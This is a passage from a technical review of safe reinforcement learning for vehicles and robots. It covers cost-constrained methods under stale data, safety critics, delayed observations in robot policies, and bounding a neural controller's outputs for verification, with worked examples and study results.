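The change of baseline can cause a programming error. Suppose the old policy $\beta$ had a cost of 20, the current policy has a cost of 24, and the limit is 25. The learner averages the recorded costs, gets 20, and allows the next update to add 5. If it measures the update's effect relative to the current policy, the cost can rise to 29. To avoid this, the learner must measure the baseline and the advantages relative to the same policy. If that policy is $\beta$, the importance ratios already include the increase from 20 to 24, so the next update can add only 1. The advantage realignment of Honari and colleagues estimates advantages for the current policy, so a learner that applied it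 to costs would also need to estimate the current policy's total cost.

It also matters which policy the trust region is centred on. A small radius around $\pi_0$ limits the forward lag, but not how far $\pi_0$ has moved from $\beta$. A radius around $\beta$ limits the whole distance, but if $\pi_0$ is already outside it, the learner has to move back towards $\beta$ before it can improve the policy.

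### A multiplier that reacts late

The Lagrangian method maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the price of one unit of cost. In each round the learner collects drives, moves the policy along the gradient of this expression, and then changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. It therefore starts to rise only after a violation, and may take many updates to reach the right level. It may then overshoot and make the policy too cautious. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe this delay in *CSPO* as a well-known weakness of the method.

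An invented example shows what stale cost data add. Let $x$ be the policy's cost, and let the return be highest at $x=40$ and fall off as $-\tfrac12(x-40)^2$. With a policy step size of 0.5, a multiplier step size of 0.2 and a limit of 25, each round performs

$$x\leftarrow x+0.5\,(40-x-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+0.2\,(x_{\text{measured}}-25)\big).$$

Both updates use the values from before the round. Training starts at a safe cost of 20 with $\lambda=0$. One run uses the current measured cost, and the other uses a measured cost that is eight updates old but keeps everything else current.

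| Update | Cost, fresh data | λ, fresh data | Cost, old data | λ, old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 5.4 | 38.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
| 17 | 24.5 | 15.3 | 25.8 | 20.0 |
| 28 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 36.4 |
| 40 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 0 |

Even with fresh data, the cost exceeds the limit for 12 updates before settling at 25. With stale data, it exceeds the limit for 17 updates and rises as high as it would with no limit. The multiplier then keeps rising long after the cost has fallen, because it still responds to the earlier violations. The policy becomes so cautious that its cost drops to 2.7, the multiplier falls back to zero, and the cycle starts again.

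A small enough multiplier step stops the cycle. With fresh data, the swings die out at any step size below 1, but with data eight updates old, the step size has to be below about 0.15. A smaller step also makes the multiplier rise more slowly after the first violation, so that violation lasts longer. To avoid both problems, the policy has to change more slowly too.

In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a Lagrange multiplier reacted too late even without stale data. They compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of trust-region steps. The main difference was the multiplier, which CPO recalculates from scratch in every iteration. One task rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but limited how much it could leave a narrower safe area. The Lagrangian version stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration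 350. Its constraint cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks, but sometimes reduced the return substantially.

Using a fixed penalty weight for safety violations didn't solve the problem either. In the same circle task, a weight of 1 led to very large violations, while at a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

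Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that acts as soon as a violation appears. Let $g$ be the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), replaces the multiplier with

$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(g,0)}{\|\nabla g\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. If the cost changes steeply with the parameters, a small push is enough, so the correction is weaker. In the example above, with fresh data and $\alpha=0.85$, it would lower the highest cost from 37 to 33. If the learner also measured $g$ eight updates late, the correction would start as late as the multiplier does, and the cost would still reach 40. Belouadah and colleagues leave delayed cost signals to future work.

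In nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, CSPO's average cost over the last 100 training epochs was always below the limit. PPO-Lag, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, averaged above it in four tasks, although only its cost of 30.5 in a swimming task was clearly too high given the variation between seeds. CPO averaged 33.3 in a task where a simulated car had to press buttons. All three methods learn from data collected by the current policy, so these violations show that the limit is hard to keep even without stale data.

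### A critic that underestimates cost

Many methods train a second critic, called a *safety critic*, to estimate the future cost of a state or action instead of using recorded costs directly. If the safety critic learns from a buffer of past drives, it can underestimate the cost of the current policy.

In the simplest case, the policy gets riskier as it learns. Suppose the cost per drive has risen steadily from 10 to 30 over the period the buffer covers. The average over the buffer is 20, so the policy appears to meet a limit of 25 even though its current cost is 30.

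Capped importance ratios remove only part of this error. In the earlier steering example, the current policy steers right 80% of the time, but V-trace evaluates a policy that steers right 71% of the time. If each right turn has a safety cost of 1 and each left turn has a cost of 0, the safety critic converges to a cost of 0.71 per step instead of 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, it estimates a total discounted cost of 71 instead of 80.

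The error changes sign when the policy becomes more careful. If the current policy steers right only 20% of the time, the same cap makes the critic evaluate a policy that steers right 29% of the time, so its estimate is too high. In both cases the critic lags behind the policy. If its estimate sets the multiplier, the multiplier stays too low while risk is growing and too high after risk has fallen, which contributes to the oscillation.

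Random errors add to the underestimate because the policy favors actions with low estimated costs. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates is then about 3.5 on average. Data from cars that try that action correct the critic's estimate, but if the data arrive late, the policy keeps choosing the action in the meantime.

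Belouadah and colleagues include a partial safeguard in how they apply PPO's clipping to costs. For each recorded action with importance ratio $w$, they use

$$\max\big(w\,A^C,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A^C\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is PPO's clip range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action has become 1.6 times as likely, the estimate uses the full factor of 1.6 when the action raises cost but only 1.2 when it reduces cost. Clipping can therefore raise the predicted cost but never lower it. Clipping doesn't help if the advantage $A^C$ is wrong because the critic learned from old data.

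Achiam and colleagues instead built a margin into the cost by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests, this made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors. Their prediction model learned from new drives at every iteration, so an asynchronous version would have to keep that model up to date as well.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO-Lag, which learns from fresh data, with SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method that learns from a replay buffer, on 11 simulated tasks with a cost limit of zero. SAC-Lag had the lower average cost in eight of the tasks, which is not what we would expect if replay were the main cause of violations. In one hopping task, however, its average cost was 17.1, against 1.4 for PPO-Lag. The methods differ in much more than the age of their data,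 so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of replay. Rao and colleagues also do not report how accurate the cost estimates were.

An experiment to test whether safety constraints hold on stale data would have to vary the age of the data and count violations. Honari and colleagues varied the age but measured only returns, while the studies by Achiam, Belouadah, Rao and their colleagues measured costs without varying the age. A new experiment could do both by running the tasks on which Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO with the policy buffer that Honari and colleagues used to simulate lag, and recording the cost of every intermediate policy.

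### The safety Bellman operator

A limit on expected cost allows some violations. Rao and colleagues propose a method in which, in theory, the learned policy never enters an unsafe state. Like Q-learning, the method improves its value estimates with an update rule called a Bellman operator. Its operator combines reward and safety in a single estimate.

It starts from a *safety margin* $g(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car at offset $y$ in a lane with a limit of 1.8 metres, this could be $1.8-|y|$. For a given policy $\pi$, the safety critic learns

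$$Y(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\big\{g(s),\ \mathbb{E}[Y(s',\pi(s'))]\big\}.$$

Because of the minimum, $Y$ reflects the smallest margin the car will reach later, so one bad moment cannot be averaged away. The joint value then uses $Y$ as a cap on the reward the policy can still collect:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,g(s)\}+\gamma\min\big\{r+\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')],\ Y(s,a)\big\}.$$

The full version also assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step, such as the most harmful gust of wind.

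The two quantities have different units, so a constant $K$ multiplies the margin. Suppose an action leads to a future worth 60 in rewards and keeps a safety value of 0.5 metres. With $K=1$, the cap cuts the action's value from 60 to 0.5, while $K=1{,}000$ raises the cap to 500, which has no effect. At $K=1{,}000$, an action that leads out of the lane, with a safety value of $-0.1$ metres, gets a cap of $-100$, so no reward can make it attractive. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires $K$ to be at least 101 divided by the smallest safety value the safe policies reach. That is 202 for half a metre, and more if these policies come closer to the boundary.

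In a small problem that they could solve exactly, Rao and colleagues rewarded a moving point for heading to a target outside its safe range. At $K=20{,}000$, the method found the best safe policy. At $K=1{,}000$, its return was on average 5.6 below that of the best safe policy, while a simple rule that banned unsafe actions was only 0.3 below. The smaller $K$ reduced the return, but none of these policies left the safe range.

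The convergence proof requires the safety critic to learn much faster than the joint value, so that its estimates match the current policy before that policy changes. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the estimates end up close to values that rank safe actions above unsafe ones. The safety critic must also give clearly negative values to actions that could lead out of the safe region.

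Rao and colleagues extend the proof to what they call asynchronous settings, in which each update may revise only some entries of the table. The extension requires that every entry keeps receiving its share of updates and that the safety critic remains faster. The updates still use the current estimates, so the extension does not cover late gradients or old policies. Delay could also break the assumption that the safety critic is faster, because if its updates arrive late, it no longer matches the current policy when the joint value changes.

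Even where the extension applies, it preserves only guarantees that hold in the limit, after learning has converged. Rao and colleagues say that safety throughout training would also require a safe starting point and a safe way to explore. Fleet cars that learn on the road would therefore have no guarantee from this theorem until training was over.

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks, which gives up the strict guarantee. They tested the trained policies on the 11 tasks, with 1,500 runs per task and an adversary that disturbed the robot. The highest average cost was 0.03. PPO-Lag's average cost in one running task was 152.9, with a standard deviation of 341.1 across five training seeds, which is about what you would get if one seed had a cost near 760 and the other four had costs near zero. Rao and colleagues' tests are strong evidence for the safety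 of the finished policies, but they don't cover earlier versions.

### Zero or bounded violation during training

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) guarantee safety during training for problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and the guarantee depends on what it does know at the start.

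For zero violation, it needs a policy that it knows to be strictly safe, with a cost $c_0$ below the limit $d$. The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step of the episode. If $N$ is that count and $S$ the number of states, it adds

$$(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N}$$

to the estimated cost, where $Z$ grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of episodes. The estimated cost is therefore too high until there are enough data. The algorithm uses the known safe policy until even this pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. It then considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and picks the one with the highest optimistic return. With a probability as close to 1 as desired, every policy it uses has an expected cost within the limit. A single drive can still exceed it.

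This approach should cope well with stale data, although Liu and colleagues assume that the results of all earlier episodes are available. The learner estimates how the environment responds to each action, which does not depend on the policy that chose the action. Late data only make the counts smaller. If 20 of 100 visits have not arrived, the added cost is 12% higher, so the learner is more cautious but not wrong. A car running an outdated policy should also stay within the limit, because that policy met the limit under a more pessimistic estimate. Both arguments fail if the road has changed since the data were collected.

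The difficulty is the amount of data needed. With 100 states, five actions, ten steps per episode, ten billion episodes and a 1% chance of failure, reducing the added cost to 0.1 for one action in one state at one step takes more than four billion visits. A car with a camera has far more than 100 states.

Liu and colleagues prove a weaker result for a learner that knows a policy with cost $c_0$ exists but not which policy it is. Their second algorithm uses a multiplier and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. The early tightening makes the multiplier rise sooner. The total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts, whereas the proven bound for several earlier methods grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

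The total violation is a net figure, because episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. If the expected cost alternates between 10 and 40 with a limit of 25, the total never exceeds 15, even though half of the episodes use a policy that breaks the limit.

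## What happens when a robot or vehicle acts while it is still computing or learning?

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second steers using a picture half a second old, the command fits a place 10 metres behind the car. This observation delay remains after training ends, unlike stale gradients and old driving data.

Large networks have made this delay longer. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0, a widely used robot model, needs about 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to compute its next actions, and that some other open models need over 300. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 metres in 100 milliseconds and 6 metres in 300.

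### Why the latest picture is not enough

When commands take effect late, the right next command depends on the commands still pending as well as the latest picture. Suppose a lane-keeping car makes ten decisions a second, and each takes effect half a second after the picture it is based on. The latest picture shows the car 1 metre left of the centreline, and five earlier commands have yet to take effect. The next command should be to go straight if those five will bring the car back to the centre, but to steer right if all five are commands to go straight.

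Reinforcement learning normally assumes the *Markov property*, which means the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. A delayed picture on its own doesn't have this property.

A one-line model shows the damage. Let the command $u_t$ shift the car's offset, so that $y_{t+1}=y_t+u_t$, and let the controller correct a fraction $b$ of the offset in a picture $d$ steps old:

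$$y_{t+1}=y_t-b\,y_{t-d}.$$

This is the equation for late gradients with different letters, so it has the same stability limit. At a delay of five steps, $b$ must be below 0.285. If $b=0.5$ and the car has been driving straight, 1 metre left of centre, when the controller takes over, it reaches the centreline after two steps. The next four commands still come from pictures taken before it moved, so after six steps it is 2 metres right of centre, outside the 1.8-metre limit, and its later swings keep growing.

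But the car has a record of its own commands. In this model, the present offset is the old one plus everything commanded since:

$$y_t=y_{t-d}+u_{t-d}+\dots+u_{t-1}.$$

If the controller instead corrects a fraction $b$ of this sum, the loop becomes $y_{t+1}=(1-b)\,y_t$, which is stable for any $b$ between 0 and 2, the same range as without delay.

The general remedy is to treat the old observation and the queued actions together as the state, $(s_{t-d},a_{t-d},\dots,a_{t-1})$. This determines where the car is now if the car responds predictably and nothing else moves. When there is randomness, it determines the probabilities of where the car could be, which is enough to restore the Markov property.

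Adding the queued commands to the state makes the state space larger. With 100 states, five possible commands and a delay of five steps, there are $100\times5^5=312{,}500$ combinations, and with a delay of ten steps there are almost a billion. This rules out methods that count visits to every state, such as the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues. For a neural network, a queue of ten commands to seven joints adds only 70 inputs, but the network still has to learn to infer the present state from them.

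The queue also contains no information about what happened outside the car after the picture was taken, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### Action chunks and asynchronous inference

Most of the 2026 robot studies use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. These networks are too slow to run for every command, so each run produces an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands. With synchronous inference, the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops, and computes the next one. With *asynchronous inference*, it computes the next chunk while still carrying out the current one. "Asynchronous" here refers to how the policy runs, not how it was trained.

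The robot used by Gao, Nong and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothRL*, takes 30 commands a second and receives a new chunk of 32 commands every 0.2 seconds. The robot executes only six commands from each chunk:

| Commands in the chunk | What happens to them |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Their time has passed before the chunk is ready; the robot has executed the previous chunk instead |
| 7–12 | The robot executes them |
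| 13–32 | The next chunk replaces them |

The robot therefore acts on pictures between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds old. At 20 m/s, that is 4 to 8 metres.

Computing time varies from one chunk to the next, so Gao and colleagues set a fixed budget of six commands. If the computer finishes early, the new chunk waits. This makes the observations slightly older but keeps the delay constant, which makes learning easier. A computation that overruns the budget misses its handover and, as they acknowledge, destabilises the loop. A vehicle with this design would need a proven upper limit on computing time, because a good average would not prevent a missed handover.

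Successive chunks come from different pictures, so the commands can jump between chunks. A common remedy, *real-time chunking*, makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the commands already queued. This reduces the jerk but adds no information about what has changed in the scene.

A robot arm over a table can avoid the problem by pausing while it computes, whereas a car at speed keeps moving. The synchronous results below are therefore useful for comparison, but a moving vehicle can't operate synchronously.

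### What half a second costs a robot arm

The most systematic measurements come from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DelayOPSD*. They used LIBERO, a simulated set of 40 tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, at 20 commands a second. Simulated time stood still while the policy computed, so they could set the delay exactly. They tested every delay from 0 to 10 steps on two models, with 2,000 episodes per setting. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

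| Delay in steps | SmolVLA, unchanged | SmolVLA, retrained | π0.5, unchanged | π0.5, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | – | 97.6 | – |
| 1 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| 5 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 94.3 | 97.2 |
| 10 | 70.4 | 78.7 | 86.6 | 95.9 |

Half a second of delay lowered the unchanged models' scores by 11 to 13 points in tasks where most objects lie still until the arm touches them. In Kinetix, a collection of fast-moving simulated tasks, a delay of only four steps lowered success from 91.5% to 49.0%. The harm depends on how much the scene changes during the delay, so a delay limit in milliseconds that is safe for one machine may not be safe for another.

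Kim and colleagues also measured how much the delay changed the policy's actions in different situations, by taking the squared difference between the actions it computed from the old observation and from the current one. With a delay of ten steps, the difference was 0.005 in situations from human demonstrations. In situations that the delayed policy reached by itself, it was 0.047 in successful episodes and 0.37 in failed ones. An engineer who tested a driving policy by replaying recordings of good driving with half a second of delay might therefore see almost no effect, because the effect appears once the car has drifted into situations that good drivers rarely reach.

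Their retraining method uses this finding. They run the delayed policy, record what it does, and use the recordings to train one copy of the policy, the *student*, to match the output of another copy, the *teacher*. The teacher receives the observation from the moment when the new actions will start. The student receives the older observation and the queued actions. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning because it uses no reward.

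At a delay of ten steps, SmolVLA reached 70.2% when the training situations came from demonstrations, 75.5% when they came from the policy running without delay, and 78.7% when they came from the delayed policy. The queued actions contributed 2.6 of those points for SmolVLA and 4.2 points for π0.5. These gains are smaller than we would expect from the lane-keeping model, perhaps because the network can predict much of its own queue from the old image.

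Retraining did less to help the policy recover from failures. Kim and colleagues reset the simulator to states from failed episodes, in scenes that the policy could solve without delay. Even without delay, the policy completed the task from only 10.4% of these states. The delayed policy completed it from 6.8%, and the retrained policy from 8.4%.

On a real robot arm with a half-second delay, each method had 100 trials. The unchanged policy succeeded in 59% of trials when it paused to compute and 46% when it didn't. The retrained policy succeeded in 62% without pausing, and needed 29.5 seconds per successful trial instead of 40.7. Its 16-point gain over the unchanged policy without pauses has a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 30 points, so its three-point lead over the pausing version could easily be due to chance.

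### Separating fast control from slow perception

A policy can also react sooner if its fast computation doesn't have to wait for its slow one. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026) splits the policy into two networks. A large vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction and writes the result into a memory of fixed size. A much smaller network computes the motor commands from this memory, the memory's age and the current camera images. Only the smaller network's computing time delays the robot's reactions.

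Dey and colleagues then gave the large model less and less computing time on the LIBERO tasks. The success rate of a baseline modelled on π0, which has to run the large model before every new chunk, fell from 81.5% to 45.0%, while the asynchronous policy's stayed between 79.0% and 84.8%.

The split alone does not explain this result. Dey and colleagues trained the same architecture with different ranges of memory age and varied how often the large model refreshed the memory:

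| Memory age in training (steps) | Synchronous | 5 per second | 2.5 per second | 1 per second | 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 1–8 | 79.5% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| 1–40 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 1–80 | 81.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

The small network received current images in every case, yet without training on old memory it almost always failed at the slowest refresh rate. At LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second, a refresh every two seconds leaves the memory up to 40 steps old, plus computing time. The policy trained on ages up to 40 coped with that, while the one trained on ages up to 8 was already failing often when refreshes were 8 steps apart. The policy's tolerance for delay roughly matches the delays it met in training, and outside that range success drops sharply. (Each cell comes from 500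 episodes, so differences of two or three points could be chance.)

Fast reactions helped most when the scene changed. In one test of two policies that had learned from demonstrations, the target object jumped 5 centimetres sideways when the gripper came within 10 centimetres of it. The baseline's success rate fell from 83.2% to 9.5%, and the asynchronous policy's fell from 89.4% to 51.5%.

Drones have a similar mismatch because they need fast control but carry slow sensors. In *Agile in the Face of Delay*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a drone with reinforcement learning to fly between obstacles. Its laser scanner delivers ten scans a second, while the policy issues 100 commands a second. The policy bases each command on the drone's latest speed and orientation, the latest available scan, and the age of that scan. If a scan 0.1 seconds old shows a tree 3 metres ahead and the drone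 has been flying towards it at 2.5 m/s, the tree is now 2.75 metres away. The policy can learn this correction because it receives the drone's speed and the scan's age.

The drone first trained with simulated scans at 100 per second and no delay, and then with slow scans of varying age. Li and colleagues call the framework asynchronous reinforcement learning, but the asynchrony is between perception and control, and the learner is ordinary PPO.

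In 2,000 simulated flights per setting, the drone reached its goal 93.67% of the time with 100 scans a second and 91.08% with ten. The success rate of NavRL, an earlier learned system that issues a new command only when a new scan arrives, fell from 86.96% to 75.37%. When Li and colleagues removed the scan's age from the inputs, success fell by 8.4 percentage points at the highest speed they tested and by 9.7 points at the highest obstacle density. The real drone flew through a forest and a cluttered room at an average of 1.3 m/s, but Li and colleagues don't give the number of attempts. The correction by speed and age works only for stationary obstacles, and they name fast-moving obstacles as an unsolved problem.

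### Reinforcement learning under inference delay

If the policy keeps learning while it runs with a delay, the learner has to match each reward to the actions that led to it. Models such as π0 produce actions by refining random noise step by step. Zhu and colleagues freeze a large model of this kind and train a small policy to choose its starting noise.

In the simplest version, the small policy receives only the observation from the start of the computation. Zhu and colleagues' method, Asynchronous RL with Intermediate Information (ARLI), also gives it the queue of actions that the robot will execute in the meantime and a newer observation taken partway through the computation. The small policy can use the newer observation because the large model interprets the images before it needs the starting noise. On their real robot, the full computation took 10 control steps at 60 steps a second,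 and the newer observation was 7 steps old when the new actions began. It is only 50 milliseconds fresher than the first observation, but it can show a disturbance that isn't reflected in the queue.

They also bound what the remaining delay costs. Let the policy choose $k$ actions at a time, and let $\omega_d$ be the largest loss in expected return from choosing the next chunk $d$ steps early. The learned policy's return $V$ then satisfies

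$$V^*-V\le\frac{\omega_d}{1-\gamma^{\,k-d}},$$

where $V^*$ is the best return for a policy that also acts in chunks of $k$ but has no delay. With $\gamma=0.99$, chunks of 20 and a delay of 10, the loss is at most about ten times $\omega_d$. In a fully predictable world $\omega_d$ is zero, since the queue then says where the robot will be. On a busy road it could be large, and the theorem doesn't supply its value. The comparison is also with a policy that can't react within a chunk, so the bound leaves out whatever chunking itself costs.

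In simulation, Zhu and colleagues tested delays of 2 to 4 steps on a swimming task and delays of 10 and 20 steps on a two-armed handover. When both ARLI and the simpler version used real-time chunking, ARLI's success declined more slowly as the delay increased. ARLI also outperformed an alternative in which a small network corrects every command using the latest observation.

They then trained two real robot arms to plug in a connector, put a shoe in a bag and position a bag. Success rose from about 40% to nearly 100% within 100 to 125 episodes. On two tasks, the simpler versions struggled to reach 80% in the same time. Without the newer observation, ARLI did about as well on the first two tasks but failed to reach a high success rate on the third. These rates are averages over the last ten training episodes, and ten successes in a row would not be very surprising even if the true success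 rate were 75%.

Gao and colleagues instead train a network that adds small corrections to the commands themselves. A critic estimates the value of a chunk, and its gradient shows how to change each command. But 26 of the 32 commands in a chunk never reach the motors. If the gradient passed through all of them, a successful throw would also reinforce commands that had no part in it. The policy therefore maximises

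$$Q\big(s,\ \tilde a_{1:6},\ \pi_\theta(s)_{7:12}\big),$$

where $\tilde a_{1:6}$ are the queued commands, which the learner treats as fixed. The critic needs them because the robot's position at the handover depends on them. Only commands 7 to 12 receive a gradient.

| Task | Before training | After 150 episodes | After 250 episodes | Test trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing an object into a bin | 39% | 72% | 94% | 18 |
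| Putting a cap on a pen | 8% | 67% | 83% | 12 |
| Cutting open a box | 30% | 20% | 90% | 10 |

The gains are large, but they come from one training run per task, each tested on the positions used in training. The delay was the same throughout and there was no synchronous run, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from handling delay correctly and how much from 250 episodes of practice with a human operator correcting the robot. Performance can also fall during training, as it did on the box task, where the robot succeeded less often after 150 episodes than before training.

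### Learning on a robot without stopping it

On a single robot, training can delay observations. If one program both controls the robot and updates the policy, the robot has to wait for every update. Yuan and Mahmood (2022), in *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, measured the effect on an industrial arm that learned from camera images to point at a red target on a screen. Earlier projects, including Gu and colleagues' 2017 work on opening doors, had trained real robots asynchronously, but Yuan and Mahmood found no systematic comparison with sequential training.

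In the asynchronous version, one process controlled the arm with the latest policy while others updated that policy. The arm received a command every 40 milliseconds, however long the updates took. In the sequential version, the interval was 80 milliseconds for updates that needed little computation, 120 for high-resolution images and 200 for large batches. A car moving at 20 m/s would travel 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4 metres in 200.

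When updates needed little computation, the two versions learned about equally well. When updates needed much more, the asynchronous version was clearly better, and the sequential version's performance dropped more on a moving target than on a fixed one. The asynchronous arm acts on newer pictures, but its policy may be one or more updates behind the learner. This looks like a good trade for one robot with one learner, but the policy lag would be much longer in a large fleet with a slow network.

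Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues (2025), in *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot*, repeated the comparison on a different arm, with 25 two-hour runs for each of four settings. The asynchronous versions, again at 40 milliseconds, earned significantly higher returns than the synchronous ones at 75 and 80 milliseconds. The asynchronous version with high-resolution images even beat the synchronous one with low-resolution images, despite making fewer gradient updates. Parsaee and colleagues attribute this to the faster response and the larger amount of data, but the experiment can't separate these two causes. The asynchronous arm took 108,000 steps in the time the synchronous one took 57,600 or 54,000.

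Both teams kept the arm inside a fixed region of space to avoid damage. They report returns but not how often a learning policy tried to leave that region, which would have been a simple measure of safety.

### Success rates and safety

| Study | Did the delay vary? | What was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, 0 to 10 steps in simulation; fixed on the real arm | Success, time, smoothness |
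| Dey and colleagues | Yes, the age of the slow model's memory | Success, time, smoothness |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, two scan rates | Goals reached, speed |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes in simulation; fixed on the real arms | Success, successes per hour |
| Gao and colleagues | No | Success, smoothness |
| Yuan and Mahmood | Only the interval between commands | Return |
| Parsaee and colleagues | Only the interval between commands | Return |

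None of these studies varied the policy lag during training, and none reports a separate rate of collisions or other safety violations. The drone study comes closest to reporting one, because a drone that crashes doesn't reach its goal and counts as a failure. With ten scans a second, about 178 of the 2,000 flights failed. These failures could all have been collisions, or many could have been flights that left the permitted area, and the difference matters to an engineer who has to limit the risk of a crash. None of the studies tested a run-time shield, although shields for delayed observations exist.

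There is even less evidence for cars. The path-following simulation described earlier compared two ways of handling late gradients, not different delays. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* includes a safety constraint in simulated driving, but it synchronises its parallel learners, so it can't show how asynchrony affects that constraint.

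A policy update can also change the observation delay. In the lane-keeping model, a controller that corrects half of the offset it observes is stable at delays of up to two steps and unstable at three. Suppose the delay is two steps, and engineers replace the controller's network with a larger one that gives the same command for every picture but takes a tenth of a second longer. At ten decisions a second, this adds one step of delay, which is enough to send the car out of its lane. A test that compares only the two networks' commands would not detect the problem.

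## How can a trained controller be verified?

Verifying a controller means proving that it meets a stated safety property under a stated model, or at least bounding the probability that it fails. The controllers in this section have finished training, so their parameters are fixed.

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, says that besides the policy, a proof needs a model of the vehicle, its surroundings and the states that can occur, as well as a definition of safety that a computer can evaluate. Both are hard to write down because nobody knows exactly how other drivers will move, and an overly cautious definition may make standing still the only provably safe action at a busy junction.

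| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | The network and a range of inputs | All outputs for those inputs lie within certain limits | Wide input ranges |
| Reachability analysis | Also a model of the vehicle and a set of starting states | Where the vehicle can be at each step, up to a time limit | Long time spans, many state variables |
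| Lyapunov function | Also a function that measures the distance from the target | The vehicle returns to its target from a whole region | Finding the function, many state variables |
| Model checking | A model with finitely many states | A rule holds on every possible run of the model | The number of states |
| Statistical testing | Many trial runs | The failure rate is probably below some limit | Very low failure rates |

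### Bounding a network's output

The one-parameter vehicle from the earlier sections is small enough to verify by hand. Its offset from the centreline follows $x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t$, and training produced a network that computes $u=-0.8x$, which is close to the best setting. The task is to prove that a vehicle starting within 1 metre of the centreline stays within 1 metre of it.

With the formula for $u$ this is easy. The next offset is $0.4x$, so from $[-1,1]$ it lies in $[-0.4,0.4]$. A verifier, however, gets a network and not a formula. The smallest suitable network has two rectified linear units (ReLUs):

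$$u=-0.8\max(0,x)+0.8\max(0,-x).$$

*Interval bound propagation* computes a lower and an upper limit for the result of every operation. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, both units output values in $[0,1]$, so $u$ is in $[-0.8,0.8]$. Since $1.2x$ is in $[-1.2,1.2]$, the next offset is in $[-2,2]$. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the calculation ignores how $u$ depends on $x$. It allows for an offset of 1 together with a command of 0.8, although the network always steers against the offset.

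Splitting the range into four equal pieces restores enough of the connection:

| Offset x | 1.2x | Command u | Bound on next offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −1.2 to −0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.6 to 0 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.4 to 0 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 1.2 | −0.8 to −0.4 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

Every bound lies within $[-1,1]$. A vehicle that starts in this interval is therefore still in it after one step, and the same argument applies to each later step, so it never leaves. Splitting the interval into only two halves would not have been enough, because the bound for $[0,1]$ reaches 1.2.

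Splitting each of six state variables into four pieces gives 4,096 boxes, which is manageable. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same split would give $4^{3072}$ boxes, more than any computer could check. The leading tools therefore try to get better bounds before they split the inputs.

*Linear bound propagation* limits each unit by straight lines in $x$ instead of by constants. On $[-1,1]$, $\max(0,x)$ is at least $\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $\max(0,-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Putting both into the formula for $u$ gives

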